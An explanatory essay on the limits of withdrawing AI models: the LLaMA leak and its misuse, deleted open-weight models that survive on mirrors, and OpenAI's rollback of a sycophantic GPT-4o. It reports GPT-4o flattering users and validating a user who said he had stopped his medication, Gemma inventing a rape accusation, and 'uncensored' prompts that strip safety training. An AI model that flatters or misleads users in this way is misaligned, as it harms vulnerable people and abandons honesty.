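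Meta evidently knew about the leak by the time of Presser's interview, so it took at most four days to find out. In Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online*, Meta did not deny the leak, but said that some people had "tried to circumvent the approval process" and that it still believed in its release strategy.

### The takedown requests

Meta then tried to have copies removed from other websites. Around March 6, Clément Delangue, the head of Hugging Face, posted a notice saying that Meta had requested the removal of a user's LLaMA repository, and warned people against uploading the weights. Vice attributed the notice to GitHub, but it probably came from Hugging Face, since Delangue posted it. *Runaway LLaMA*, an article from Andrew Ng's company DeepLearning.AI, reports that users had put copies on both GitHub and Hugging Face and that Meta filed requests to remove them.

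On March 20, a firm acting for Meta (2023) sent GitHub a copyright notice about one repository, Presser's "llama-dl". The firm had looked at some of the repository's forks and believed that all or most infringed Meta's rights in the same way, so GitHub applied the notice to the whole network of 403 repositories.

GitHub removed 403 repositories in response to a single letter. But the letter came more than two weeks after the torrent, and by Presser's account the weights themselves were on Cloudflare's servers. The repositories apparently contained only instructions for downloading them.

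The notices probably discouraged some people. They showed that Meta still claimed its rights, so a company that built a product on LLaMA would have taken a legal risk. *Runaway LLaMA* pointed out the irony that conscientious researchers would respect Meta's copyright while bad actors would use the leaked copy anyway.

### Why the torrent kept working

Unlike a website, a torrent has no central store from which a file can be taken down. Its link is a short string of text that identifies the files by a cryptographic fingerprint, a code calculated from their contents. A user's software finds other people who have the same files, requests different pieces from several of them at once and checks each piece for errors. It also sends finished pieces to other users, so everyone who downloads the weights can help distribute them.

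Deleting the 4chan post or a GitHub page therefore removes only one place to find the link. People who already have the link stay connected to one another and can post it elsewhere. The download keeps working as long as the users who are online have a full set of pieces between them. To stop it, Meta would have had to find all of those users, in every country, and persuade them to stop sharing. Meta couldn't spoil the download with damaged files either, because the software rejects any piece that fails its check.

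A torrent stops working when nobody shares it any more, but too many people wanted LLaMA for that to happen soon. By contrast, a host can end unauthorised access to a model it runs, such as the access outsiders gained to Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 2026, by closing the route they used.

### What people built on the weights

Within days, hobbyists had LLaMA running on very modest machines. They used a program called llama.cpp, together with quantisation, which stores each weight less precisely to save space. At 4 bits per weight instead of 16, the 7-billion version shrinks from about 14 gigabytes to 3.5, with some loss of quality. Simon Willison kept a log of that week, which he published as *Stanford Alpaca, and the acceleration of on-device large language model development* (2023):

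- On March 11, Artem Andreenko reported running the 7-billion version on a Raspberry Pi, a computer the size of a credit card. It took 10 seconds to produce each token.
- On March 12, a developer called cocktailpeanut released Dalai, which let people install and run LLaMA with two short commands.
- On March 13, Anish Thite got the model working on a Pixel 6 phone at 26 seconds per token. A day later, an older phone needed only one second.

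Meta had no obvious way to use a copyright claim on the weights to remove llama.cpp, because the program is separate from the weight files it loads.

Also on March 13, a Stanford team announced Alpaca, a version of LLaMA trained to follow instructions. LLaMA was a base model like Galactica and followed instructions poorly. Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023), in *Alpaca*, started with 175 instructions and answers written by people, and had an OpenAI model, text-davinci-003, generate 52,000 more examples in the same style for less than $500. They then trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on the examples for three hours on eight rented graphics chips, for less than $100.

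The five student authors compared Alpaca's answers with those of text-davinci-003 without knowing which was which. They preferred Alpaca's answer 90 times and the OpenAI model's 89 times. This result slightly overstates Alpaca's quality. The test covered only single questions, and Taori and colleagues acknowledged that their model often invented facts, even compared with text-davinci-003, and gave the wrong capital for Tanzania. Still, the team had turned Meta's weights into something resembling a commercial chatbot for less than $600.

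Alpaca would probably have existed without the leak, because Stanford researchers were the sort of people Meta meant to approve, and the team asked Meta for guidance before releasing Alpaca's weights. The leak mattered more for people who wanted to repeat the experiment without Meta's approval. By March 16, Replicate, a company that hosts AI models, had trained its own Alpaca and published step-by-step instructions, which Willison (2023) shared on his blog. At the end of the month, researchers from Berkeley and other universities released Vicuna, a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained on conversations between ChatGPT and its users.

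### What closing the Alpaca demo undid

Stanford had also put Alpaca on a public website. A filter blocked content that broke OpenAI's usage policies, and a watermark, a statistical pattern in the choice of words, gave others some chance of recognising Alpaca's text. On March 21, eight days after the announcement, the team closed the website, citing hosting costs and "the inadequacies of our content filters". It added that the demo had mostly achieved its purpose of publicising the research.

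After the demo closed, people without a suitable computer could no longer use Stanford's model, and the university no longer paid to serve text that its filter should have caught. But the training data and code were still available, as AI Business' *That Was Fast* noted at the time. By April 2, more than 2,400 users had copied the code on GitHub, according to The Stanford Daily's *How Stanford researchers attempted to make a new ChatGPT* (2023). One of them, Stanford graduate Eric Wang, had published a variant called Alpaca-LoRA, which anyone could try in a live demo on Hugging Face.

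Taori and colleagues wrote at launch that people could get around the filter and watermark by training their own model, but judged that the benefits to research outweighed the risk. As with Galactica, the website that closed was the version with safeguards.

The Stanford team tried to respect Meta's licence. According to the European Open Source AI Index, it later published Alpaca's weights only as a "diff", a file of the differences between Alpaca's weights and LLaMA's that is useless without the original LLaMA weights. But after March 3, anyone could get those from the torrent.

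### The misuse that people predicted

Cybersecurity researcher Jeffrey Ladish told people after the leak to "Get ready for loads of personalized spam and phishing attempts." According to CyberScoop, adapting LLaMA for more elaborate attacks would take considerable skill, but using it for spam and disinformation would be easy. Chris Meserole of the Brookings Institution told the site that Meta was now in "the worst place of all", because the model was still fairly closed to the public but available to any malicious person who looked for it.

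Others doubted that much would happen. The Verge quoted the researchers Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, who had written that people kept predicting a wave of malicious use but there seemed to be no documented cases. They did not count cheating students or low-quality AI articles, because the people behind them meant no harm. Presser argued that using a language model for evil takes talent, dedication and time, which bad actors tend to lack, though he could imagine one phoning grandmothers to get their bank details.

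In an early misuse of LLaMA, Alfredo Ortega, a software engineer and 4chan user, connected the 13-billion-parameter version to the chat service Discord, where users got the resulting bot, nicknamed BasedGPT, to write hate speech. Ortega said he had downloaded his copy legitimately, not from the leak. If so, Meta's approval process did not prevent the misuse, which could have happened without the leak.

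### What researchers found in the criminal market

The best evidence on criminal use is *Malla* (Lin, Liao and colleagues, 2024), a study of 212 malicious applications of language models. Fourteen were commercial services advertised on underground markets, mostly for writing malware and phishing emails. The other 198 were projects users had set up on the public platforms Poe and FlowGPT.

Few of these systems used LLaMA. Of the 198 projects, 196 ran on hosted models from OpenAI or Anthropic, including 174 on GPT-3.5. The other two used Pygmalion-13B, a role-play model that its developers made by further training LLaMA on data that included sexual content. Lin and colleagues also obtained working samples of nine of the commercial services. Only one of these, FreedomGPT, used a Llama derivative, and its developer had started from Llama 2, which Meta published openly after the leak.

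On this study's evidence, at most two of the 212 projects can be attributed to the leak. Even those are uncertain, because Pygmalion's makers could have got LLaMA through Meta's approval process, though the leak is the more likely source given what they wanted it for.

The Llama derivatives were also poor tools. Lin and colleagues found that two older OpenAI models, Davinci-002 and Davinci-003, were better than Pygmalion-13B and FreedomGPT's model at producing malicious code and phishing material. About a fifth of FreedomGPT's answers to requests for malicious code contained code that compiled. In 50 attempts between them, none of the nine services wrote a working attack on either of two known software flaws.

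The researchers then looked for signs that criminals were using such text. They compared the services' output with 71 real phishing emails and more than 36,000 phishing web pages collected since November 2022, and found no close match. They acknowledged that their prompts and public data covered only a small part of what might exist.

This is good evidence about the market for ready-made criminal chatbots, but much weaker evidence about criminals who run a model privately. Someone who uses their own copy of LLaMA to write spam doesn't need to advertise, and the recipient can't tell which model wrote the email. Five of the 14 services also went unexamined, some because the seller took the money and sent nothing.

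The study also shows how much control hosts have in practice. On January 4, 2024, OpenAI retired Davinci-002 and Davinci-003. Three of the commercial services depended on them, so their operators had to find another model or close. Lin and colleagues found no public copies of the two models, whereas Pygmalion-13B and FreedomGPT's model were still on Hugging Face. However, sellers broke Poe's rules by offering free samples of their services there, and nobody stopped them between July 2023 and March 2024.

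### The Chinese military chatbot

The most serious reported misuse of a Llama model is military. In November 2024, Reuters' *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* (2024) described a paper published that June by six researchers at three Chinese institutions, two of them part of the Academy of Military Science, the main research body of the People's Liberation Army. The researchers had adapted a Llama model into ChatBIT, a tool for gathering and processing intelligence and supporting operational decisions. The article described these military applications as potential.

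Whether the leak played any part in the Chinese military's adaptation of Meta's model depends on which model it used, and the accounts conflict. The Decoder's *Chinese military adapts Meta's AI model despite licensing restrictions* identifies it as Llama-13B and Mobile World Live as an early Llama 13B, which would point to the leaked generation. The Japan Times (2024), which carried the Reuters report, calls it "an earlier Llama 2 13B". GZERO Media also names Llama 2 but says it came out in February 2023, when Meta announced the original. Both generations included a 13-billion-parameter version, so the size does not show which one was used.

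Whether ChatBIT used the leaked weights probably matters less than it seems, because Llama 2 had been available for almost a year when the paper appeared and the researchers could have used that instead. Meta rejected the allegation that ChatBIT had military applications, according to Mobile World Live. Its licence terms prohibit military use, but RSIS (2025), a Singapore institute for international studies, pointed out that such terms are hard to enforce once a model has been released. Meta is also unlikely to sue an army for breaching a licence.

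### Research benefits and the move to Llama 2

Meta had hoped that outsiders would study LLaMA and improve it, and they did. Douwe Kiela, an adjunct professor at Stanford, told The Stanford Daily that "the race was on" as soon as the model came out. Approved researchers could have done much of this work without the leak, but the leak brought in many hobbyists and small companies, who did some of the most useful engineering, such as getting a language model to run on a phone. Di Ferrante argued that open systems also prevent OpenAI and a few others from becoming the only organisations able to offer complex models.

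Stella Biderman, who directed the non-profit research laboratory EleutherAI, told The Verge that companies would find it harder to release anything if people did not respect their good-faith attempts to share their technology. Her worry was reasonable, since the easiest response to the leak would have been to share nothing.

In the week after the leak, Meta told reporters that it would not abandon open research, according to Fortune (2023). In July 2023 it published the weights of Llama 2 under a licence that allowed most commercial use. Willison had predicted in March, in *The Stable Diffusion moment for Large Language Models* (2023), that LLaMA would remain a proof of concept if Meta kept its restrictions, while others raced to release a fully open model. The leak may have hastened Meta's decision by showing how many people wanted the weights and how little visible harm followed. It probably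 does not fully explain the decision, because Meta's researchers had already written in the LLaMA paper that they planned to release larger models.

Once Llama 2 was out, even a complete recall of the leaked weights would have kept very little from spammers or armies, because anyone could lawfully download a newer model from the same company. The leak had given the public a model of this kind about four and a half months early, so most of the harm fairly blamed on the leak would have to come from those months.

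## Published weights that their developers tried to take back

When Meta asked websites to remove LLaMA, it could argue that nobody had permission to post it. A developer that publishes weights on purpose has usually granted that permission in the licence. Microsoft and the New York company Runway both deleted models they had published on Hugging Face, and in each case other people had copies online within days. In response to a senator's complaint, Google removed its Gemma model from one of its websites but left the weights public.

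### WizardLM-2, April 2024

On April 15, 2024, a Microsoft research team called WizardLM published two language models, WizardLM-2 7B and WizardLM-2 8x22B, and promised a third within days. The larger model has 141 billion parameters. The team made it by further training an open-weight model from the French company Mistral, and claimed that it performed nearly as well as a recent version of GPT-4.

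The weights disappeared within hours. When a Hugging Face user asked whether they would come back, WizardLM apologised and said it had "accidentally missed" a required toxicity test, which checks how readily a model produces insults, threats and similar text. The team had not released a model for months and did not know the new process. It promised to run the test quickly and republish the models. According to Slashdot's *Microsoft Takes Down AI Model Published by Beijing-Based Researchers* (2024), which summarises a report by The Information, Microsoft's rules required every model to have the approval of its Deployment Safety Board before publication.

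Microsoft noticed its mistake quickly, but 404 Media's *Microsoft Deleted Its LLM Because It Didn’t Get a Safety Test* reports that several people had already downloaded the model and uploaded it again to GitHub and Hugging Face. One of these mirrors, posted by a user called alpindale, was online by April 16. That day another user, xzuyn, changed the links in its description to point to archived copies of web pages (*Replace links with ones from Wayback Machine*). Ten days later, ethanc8 (2024) published a list of copies, *Mirrors of deleted WizardLM models*, and asked readers to add more.

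The licence allowed all of this. Microsoft's team had released both models under Apache 2.0, which lets anyone copy, change and redistribute a work, including commercially, and doesn't let the publisher revoke that permission. Microsoft might have argued that the team had no authority to grant the licence without the board's approval. It declined to comment to 404 Media, and apparently never pursued that argument, since alpindale's copy was still online in July 2026.

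The 8x22B model was too large for most home computers, so access depended largely on commercial hosts. One of them, OctoAI, had just put the model on its servers when Microsoft withdrew it, and kept offering it as "mixtral-8x22b-finetuned". OctoAI's *Toxicity test results for WizardLM 2 8x22B* describes a test of the kind Microsoft had skipped. Vijil, a firm that evaluates AI systems, gave the model 9,900 provocative prompts and used software to judge the answers. WizardLM-2 passed 98.33% of the time, compared with 89.46% for the Mistral model it was built on.

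OctoAI was selling access to WizardLM-2, so it had an interest in a good result, and an untuned base model is easy to beat. The table also gives an older Mistral model an overall score of 92.93%, which must be an error because the model scored higher in every category. Its category scores average about 98.5%, level with WizardLM-2. Still, the test results don't suggest that WizardLM-2 was unusually toxic, so withdrawing it probably prevented little harm. The withdrawal may even have attracted users, because OctoAI saw a surge of interest from people on Reddit who assumed the model must be toxic.

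The withdrawal also affected the team's other models, which became private. Hugging Face warned that some demos built on them would fail, since people had been downloading the models more than 100,000 times a month in total. There is no sign that Microsoft published WizardLM-2 again. By May 2025, members of the team had left for the Chinese company Tencent, according to aggregoctt's *Tencent hires WizardLM team, a Microsoft AI group with an odd history*, a copy of a TechCrunch article.

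Microsoft released Mage-Flow, a small image generator, in July 2026 under the MIT licence, according to ComfyUI Wiki's *Mage-Flow* (2026). That licence is about as permissive as Apache 2.0. Microsoft has since removed the model from Hugging Face, but a user named M-vdBerg, who had downloaded it around July 30, uploaded it again. In *Mage-Flow*, M-vdBerg gives no reason for the removal and offers to delete the copy if a rights holder asks. Microsoft could probably have that copy deleted by asking, but this would not remove anyone else's copy.

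### Stable Diffusion 1.5, August 2024

Runway published Stable Diffusion 1.5, a model that generates images from text, in 2022. When Runway removed it, the model had been public for far longer than WizardLM-2 had been at its removal, and the reasons for removing it were much more serious.

In December 2023, the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION, a huge index of online images used to train Stable Diffusion and other models, contained links to sexually explicit images of children. According to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*, the Stanford researchers called an older, lightly filtered version of Stable Diffusion the "most popular model for generating explicit imagery". The non-profit behind LAION immediately withdrew the index, deleted more than 2,000 links and released a cleaned version eight months later. David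 Thiel, who wrote the Stanford report, said the next step was to withdraw the "tainted models" that could still produce such images.

Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 from its Hugging Face page on August 29, 2024, eight months after the Stanford report. David Evan Harris, a researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, had asked the company a few days earlier why the model was still available. Runway described the removal as a "planned deprecation" of research models it no longer actively maintained. That may be true, but the timing suggests that Harris's question had some influence.

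By September 7, nine days after the removal, a Hugging Face account named after the model was hosting a copy. Comfy Org, which makes image-generation software, has published another, *Stable Diffusion v1.5*, and says that the file is identical to Runway's, with the same cryptographic fingerprint.

The model's licence, CreativeML OpenRAIL-M, bans harmful uses such as exploiting minors, but it lets people share the model if they pass on those restrictions. Someone who hosts a mirror on those terms therefore complies with the licence, even if another person uses the copy to generate abuse images, which breaks the licence and usually the criminal law.

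Before Runway removed the model from Hugging Face, Stability AI, the company most closely associated with Stable Diffusion, had asked the site to take down Runway's release, calling it a leak of its intellectual property. Hugging Face's *Legal issue(s)* records that Stability AI's lawyers then withdrew the request. A claim that Runway had no right to publish the model would have put the licence in doubt, and so would have been a much better basis for removing mirrors than Runway's change of mind.

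For users, the deletion was mostly an inconvenience. When aki0327, in *[License Agreement Error] runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 returns 404*, asked on Hugging Face's forum why the model's page had stopped working, another user replied with the address of a mirror containing the same files. In *runwayml/stable-diffusion-v1-5 " taken down*, muhammad-mujtaba-ai told users of a tool built on the model to switch to another source.

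### Gemma and AI Studio, late 2025

Google removed less than Microsoft or Runway had. Gemma is Google's family of open-weight models, and AI Studio is a website where developers try out Google's models. On October 31, 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, published a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, about Gemma's answer to the question "Has Marsha Blackburn been accused of rape?"

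Gemma had replied that during Blackburn's 1987 state senate campaign, a state trooper alleged that she had pressured him to obtain prescription drugs and that their relationship involved non-consensual acts. According to BusinessGhana's *Google pulls Gemma from AI Studio*, Blackburn wrote that none of this was true, that the campaign was in 1998, and that the links Gemma supplied led to error pages and unrelated articles. She had already questioned a Google representative at a Senate hearing about invented articles linking the conservative activist Robby Starbuck to child abuse.

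Late that Friday, hours after the letter appeared, Google announced that it was removing Gemma from AI Studio (Slashdot, *Google Removes Gemma Models From AI Studio After GOP Senator's Complaint*). It said Gemma was not meant for consumers with factual questions. Developers could still use the model through an API (Android Authority, *Google’s AI just talked its way into maybe its biggest trouble yet*, 2025; Digital Watch, *Google removes Gemma AI model following defamation claims*). Google's terms allow people to redistribute Gemma's weights, but no one had to do so to keep the model available, because Google had not deleted it.

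Taking Gemma off AI Studio made sense for the fault Google described. People were asking the model factual questions it was poorly suited to answer, on a website that carried Google's name, and Google could stop that within hours. Google told Blackburn that all large language models hallucinate and that the removal was enough to reduce the risk. She rejected both claims in *Blackburn Holds Google’s Feet to the Fire After Company Dodges Accountability* (Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, 2025).

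Blackburn was at least partly right on the second point. Gemma's weights can produce the same accusation on any computer that has them. If Gemma had been available only as a hosted model, Google could have blocked questions linking her name to crimes, at least until it had a better fix. But deleting Gemma altogether would not have protected her much more, because the weights were already on many machines.

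### Machines that nobody supervises

The best count of such machines comes from *Silent Brothers*, a joint project by the security research group SentinelLABS and the internet-scanning company Censys. The two groups looked for computers running Ollama, a free program that downloads open-weight models and runs them locally. Ollama normally answers requests only from the computer it runs on, but changing one setting opens it to the whole internet, often without a password.

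Over 293 days, the scans found 175,108 such computers in 130 countries. Many appeared only briefly, and 36% appeared only once. About 23,000 machines, 13% of the total, accounted for nearly 76% of sightings. An earlier study, Censys' *Ollama Drama*, found 10,600 exposed copies of Ollama. The two figures are closer than they look because the larger one counts every machine seen over nearly ten months.

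The scan missed all the computers whose owners had left Ollama's default setting alone, which are probably the great majority, so it says little about the total number of local users. It is more useful for showing which models people run and who could stop them:

- Three model families led the ranking however the researchers counted: Llama, Qwen2 (from the Chinese company Alibaba) and Gemma 2. Google had released Gemma 3 in March 2025, around the time the scanning began, and many people evidently kept the older version.
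- Compressed copies dominated. Formats that store each weight in about 4 bits made up 72% of those observed, so most of these machines were running files that somebody had converted from the developer's originals.
- The largest group of machines, 56%, was on telecom networks, which include home internet connections. The researchers could not classify the network of nearly a fifth.
- At least 201 machines used standard "uncensored" instructions telling the model to ignore its safety training. That is about 0.1% of the total, though the researchers could see only some of the instructions in use.

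A cloud provider can switch off a customer's server, but often nobody has the authority to intervene on a home connection. SentinelLABS concluded that no central action could turn this network off.

The study does not show how many people were running a withdrawn model, because it reports model families rather than individual models. Ollama's catalogue labels the smaller WizardLM-2 as "llama", for its architecture, so if the researchers relied on Ollama's labels, they would have counted Microsoft's deleted model as Llama.

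### Whether the default download matters

Developers can argue that deleting a model's official page will stop most new users, because most people take whatever that page offers, even if determined ones find a mirror. Hugging Face's figures give this some support. The WizardLM models drew over 100,000 downloads a month before they were removed. In July 2026, the page for alpindale's copy of *WizardLM 2 8x22B* showed 9,808 downloads in the previous month. The comparison is loose because the first figure covers several models, while the second covers one that was by then more than two years old. Interest would have fallen anyway, since people had better models to choose from.

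Stable Diffusion 1.5, by contrast, was still heavily downloaded after Runway deleted its copy. In November 2025, more than a year after the deletion, *SD v1.5*, the replacement account's page on Hugging Face, showed 2.36 million downloads for its main copy. These counts include automated requests, so one busy server can account for many of them, but the mirror had plainly become the new default. Its address differed from the old one only in the account name, so software developers had to change just one line.

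There is also more than one default source of models. A person who uses Ollama gets models from Ollama's catalogue and may never visit Hugging Face. In April 2026, Ollama still listed WizardLM-2, which users had downloaded 615,400 times, and described the third model as "coming soon".

Derivative models also make released weights harder to take back. *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (2025) mapped how models on Hugging Face descend from one another. For most models that had descendants, the descendants' combined downloads exceeded the model's own, often by a wide margin. Deleting only the original would leave those descendants available. More than 5% of the language models were at least five steps removed from the model they started from, and a developer trying to trace its weights would have to follow every step. People also keep making new derivatives from mirrors. The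 recipe in Hugging Face's *WizardLM 2 8x22B model stock*, which blends several models, names alpindale's copy as its base.

Platforms face the same problem when they remove models. After pressure from payment processors, Civitai, a site for sharing image models, banned models designed to recreate real people's likenesses. Users then uploaded more than 5,000 of them to Hugging Face, according to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*.

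To measure how removal affects a model's use, researchers would need to track its total use before and after removal, including mirrors and derivatives, and compare it with that of similar models that stayed up. Suitable cases are scarce. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) checked 52,227 language-model pages and found that 95, about 0.2%, had become inaccessible during the study. Some of those may only have been renamed.

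On the evidence available, removing a model has the most effect when it is new and few tools depend on it. Anyone who wants WizardLM-2 by name can still find it with a web search, though people who just want a capable chatbot will pick another one. Those who do search have to rely on a stranger's copy. ethanc8 listed the WizardLM mirrors but warned of not having checked them against the originals. M-vdBerg says the Mage-Flow mirror is identical to Microsoft's files, but its page still has an unfilled placeholder where the version number should be.

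## OpenAI's GPT-4o update, rolled back in April 2025

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing a new version of GPT-4o, the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained that it praised almost anything they told it. OpenAI rolled the model back within days, but the March version it returned to was also somewhat prone to this. In August, OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, then restored it for paying users within days because many people protested.

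### How the update made ChatGPT flatter people

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, even when it is false or bad for them. Flattery is the most obvious form. OpenAI wrote that the April version also validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions.

Many of the screenshots people shared were funny. VentureBeat (2025) describes a Reddit post in which ChatGPT said that a joke business idea, selling excrement on a stick, was genius and suggested investing $30,000 in it. In a more worrying case, recounted in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), a user claimed to have stopped taking medication and to be hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." At least one person who reported such an exchange was only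 pretending to be delusional, but the model would presumably have answered a sincere message similarly.

The fault came from training. OpenAI trains a base model on examples of good answers, then uses reinforcement learning. In this stage the model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals reflect qualities such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer. OpenAI gives each signal a weight, and the balance between the weights shapes how the model behaves.

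In a simplified example with invented numbers, a user asks about a bad business plan. An honest answer scores 8 out of 10 on the main reward signal and 3 on user approval, while a flattering answer scores 5 and 9. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest answer scores higher overall, 7.5 to 5.4. If the two signals have equal weight, the flattering answer scores higher, 7 to 5.5. The order flips when the main signal's share falls below two thirds, so a modest change in the weights can reverse which answer training favors.

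The April 2025 update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, which OpenAI believes contributed to the model's sycophancy. A thumbs-down is useful because it usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer. Nathan Lambert suggests in his newsletter, Interconnects (2025), that sycophancy probably results when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answer, as ChatGPT's users do.

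The update also included changes meant to make better use of more recent data and of memory, the feature that carries information from a user's earlier conversations into later ones. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main signal, which had been "holding sycophancy in check". It also found that memory made the flattery worse in some cases, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Outsiders can't check this diagnosis because OpenAI has published only a summary of it.

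### Why the tests missed it

Before release, OpenAI ran the new model on fixed sets of test questions covering subjects such as mathematics, coding and chat, and the results generally looked good. None of these tests tracked sycophancy, although avoiding it is one of the instructions in OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. OpenAI's safety tests focused mostly on deliberate misuse, whereas flattery harms people who use a model in good faith.

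OpenAI also A/B tested several candidate versions, giving a small share of users a new version and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. The version it chose, known internally as HH, did best. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back daily.

The A/B test was a poor check on this fault because it relied partly on thumbs ratings and side-by-side preferences. OpenAI had just trained the model on thumbs ratings, so a good score showed mainly that the training had worked. Counting return visits was no better. In an earlier month-long study of 981 people by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may be a symptom of loneliness rather than a cause, but either way it doesn't clearly show that the product is good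 for people.

The last check was a hands-on trial by staff, which OpenAI calls a "vibe check". Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, said that HH felt off. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss its sycophancy. OpenAI, by contrast, says that some testers felt the behaviour was slightly off, but that nobody had explicitly asked them to look for sycophancy and some were more concerned about tone and style. These accounts differ on whether staff had named the problem before launch, which matters for judging how avoidable it was. Georgetown Law put the company's prior knowledge first on its list of open questions.

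OpenAI released the update anyway because the users in the trial liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". The decision was understandable, because staff can mistake their own taste for the public's, and a company that lets a few uneasy testers override user data will sometimes block good updates. But nobody urgently needed this update, and a week's delay would probably have been enough to write some prompts containing bad ideas and count how often the model praised them.

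OpenAI has since promised to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's impression and the A/B results look good. Georgetown Law noted in July 2025 that the company had not arranged for anyone independent to verify its fixes.

### Three days to notice, two to reverse

OpenAI's post-mortem, with details from the other accounts, gives this sequence:

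- **Thursday, April 24:** OpenAI began the rollout.
- **Friday, April 25:** It completed the rollout. In OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company described the changes to the model's manner as "subtle" and said they made it more proactive. It did not warn users about anything, because it expected a minor update.
- **Sunday, April 27:** After two days of watching early usage and feedback, OpenAI concluded that the model was misbehaving, and changed the system prompt late that night.
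- **Monday, April 28:** It began the day-long rollback.
- **Tuesday, April 29:** Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that the rollback was complete for free users and would reach paying users later that day, according to The Decoder (2025).

OpenAI took about three days from the start of the rollout to detect the problem. After that, the first fix took hours and the complete one less than two days. Users had started complaining right away, so OpenAI could have responded most of a weekend sooner.

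In the new system prompt, OpenAI told the model to engage "warmly yet honestly" with the user. Joanne Jang, the head of Model Behavior, said in a Reddit Q&A that system prompts are too blunt to reliably control something as subtle as how a model disagrees. That would explain why the edit only partly worked.

OpenAI can notice a fault faster when it already measures for it. In June 2025 it released an update to another model, o4-mini, and withdrew it within a week after automated monitoring detected more content flags. Some faults are less obvious. On January 10, 2026, OpenAI accidentally reduced how long one of its models spent thinking in a particular setting, and it did not restore the original thinking time until February 4.

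The rollback also did not undo the replies that people had already received. ChatGPT had around 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's first statement on the incident, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company published general explanations, but Georgetown Law asked whether it had told the people who received the faulty replies. Those replies probably stayed in users' chat histories. If so, someone who continued an old conversation would have given the restored model several days of flattery as context.

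### What the rollback restored

OpenAI said that the earlier version had "more balanced" behaviour. Hill and Valentino-DeVries identified that version as GG, released in late March. Altman had already written that "the last couple of" updates were too "sycophant-y and annoying", according to Live Science's *'Annoying' version of ChatGPT pulled after chatbot wouldn't stop flattering users*, and these updates included GG.

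OpenAI rolled back only to GG, the previous version, because it wanted to keep GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. A model's weights produce all of its behaviour together, so a developer can't restore the personality from January and keep the coding ability from March. It has to choose an existing version or train a new one.

OpenAI had received warnings about the March version too. That month, Altman and other executives received puzzling emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had, and Altman asked colleagues to look into it. If the problem is taken to be the underlying tendency, OpenAI took at least a month to detect it and did not reverse it until August, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o.

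HH, the update OpenAI rolled back, was easier to catch because its flattery was absurd. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which works on AI risk, wrote that people were talking about sycophancy because GPT-4o was "really, really bad" at it. He expected future models to flatter people in ways that are harder to detect. GG, the earlier version OpenAI restored, partly fits that concern because it was the default for hundreds of millions of people without a comparable outcry.

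The obvious way to judge the rollback would be to give the same prompts to the January, March and April versions and count the sycophantic answers. OpenAI's statements include no such comparison, and the available research does not provide one. Soon after the incident, Steven Adler, a former safety researcher at OpenAI, asked in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?* what a sycophancy test would have shown if the company had run one, and whether the problem had gone away. *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), an audit of chatbots, compared GPT-4o with GPT-5, so it offers little evidence about the difference between GG and HH.

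Researchers can no longer easily run the missing test. OpenAI offered the March version to developers as chatgpt-4o-latest, a name that pointed to whatever version was current, and said it planned to bring the improvements to a dated version that would stay fixed. According to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026), OpenAI removed chatgpt-4o-latest on February 17, 2026, and the newest fixed version of GPT-4o that remains is from November 2024. Because OpenAI controls access to the model, it also controls access to the evidence, whereas published weights would have let researchers settle the matter quickly.

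### The lawsuits over GPT-4o

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine were hospitalized and three died. Some of ChatGPT's hundreds of millions of users would have had a crisis anyway, and reporters can find only the cases that somebody tells them about. These cases are enough to show that the problem deserved attention, but not to estimate how often the chatbot caused harm.

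OpenAI's own estimate has a similar limit. After releasing GPT-5, it analysed a sample of conversations and found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users, equivalent to about 560,000 people. This figure doesn't show how many of them developed those signs because of ChatGPT. The analysis also came after GPT-4o had stopped being the default model, and there is no spring figure to compare it with because OpenAI was not searching conversations for signs of distress then.

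In August 2025, the parents of Adam Raine, a California teenager who died by suicide that April, sued OpenAI for wrongful death. He had begun discussing suicide with ChatGPT in March, before the faulty update. After the suit, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards could "degrade" in long conversations. Long conversations had also brought out Bing Chat's hostility in 2023. By November, OpenAI faced five wrongful-death suits.

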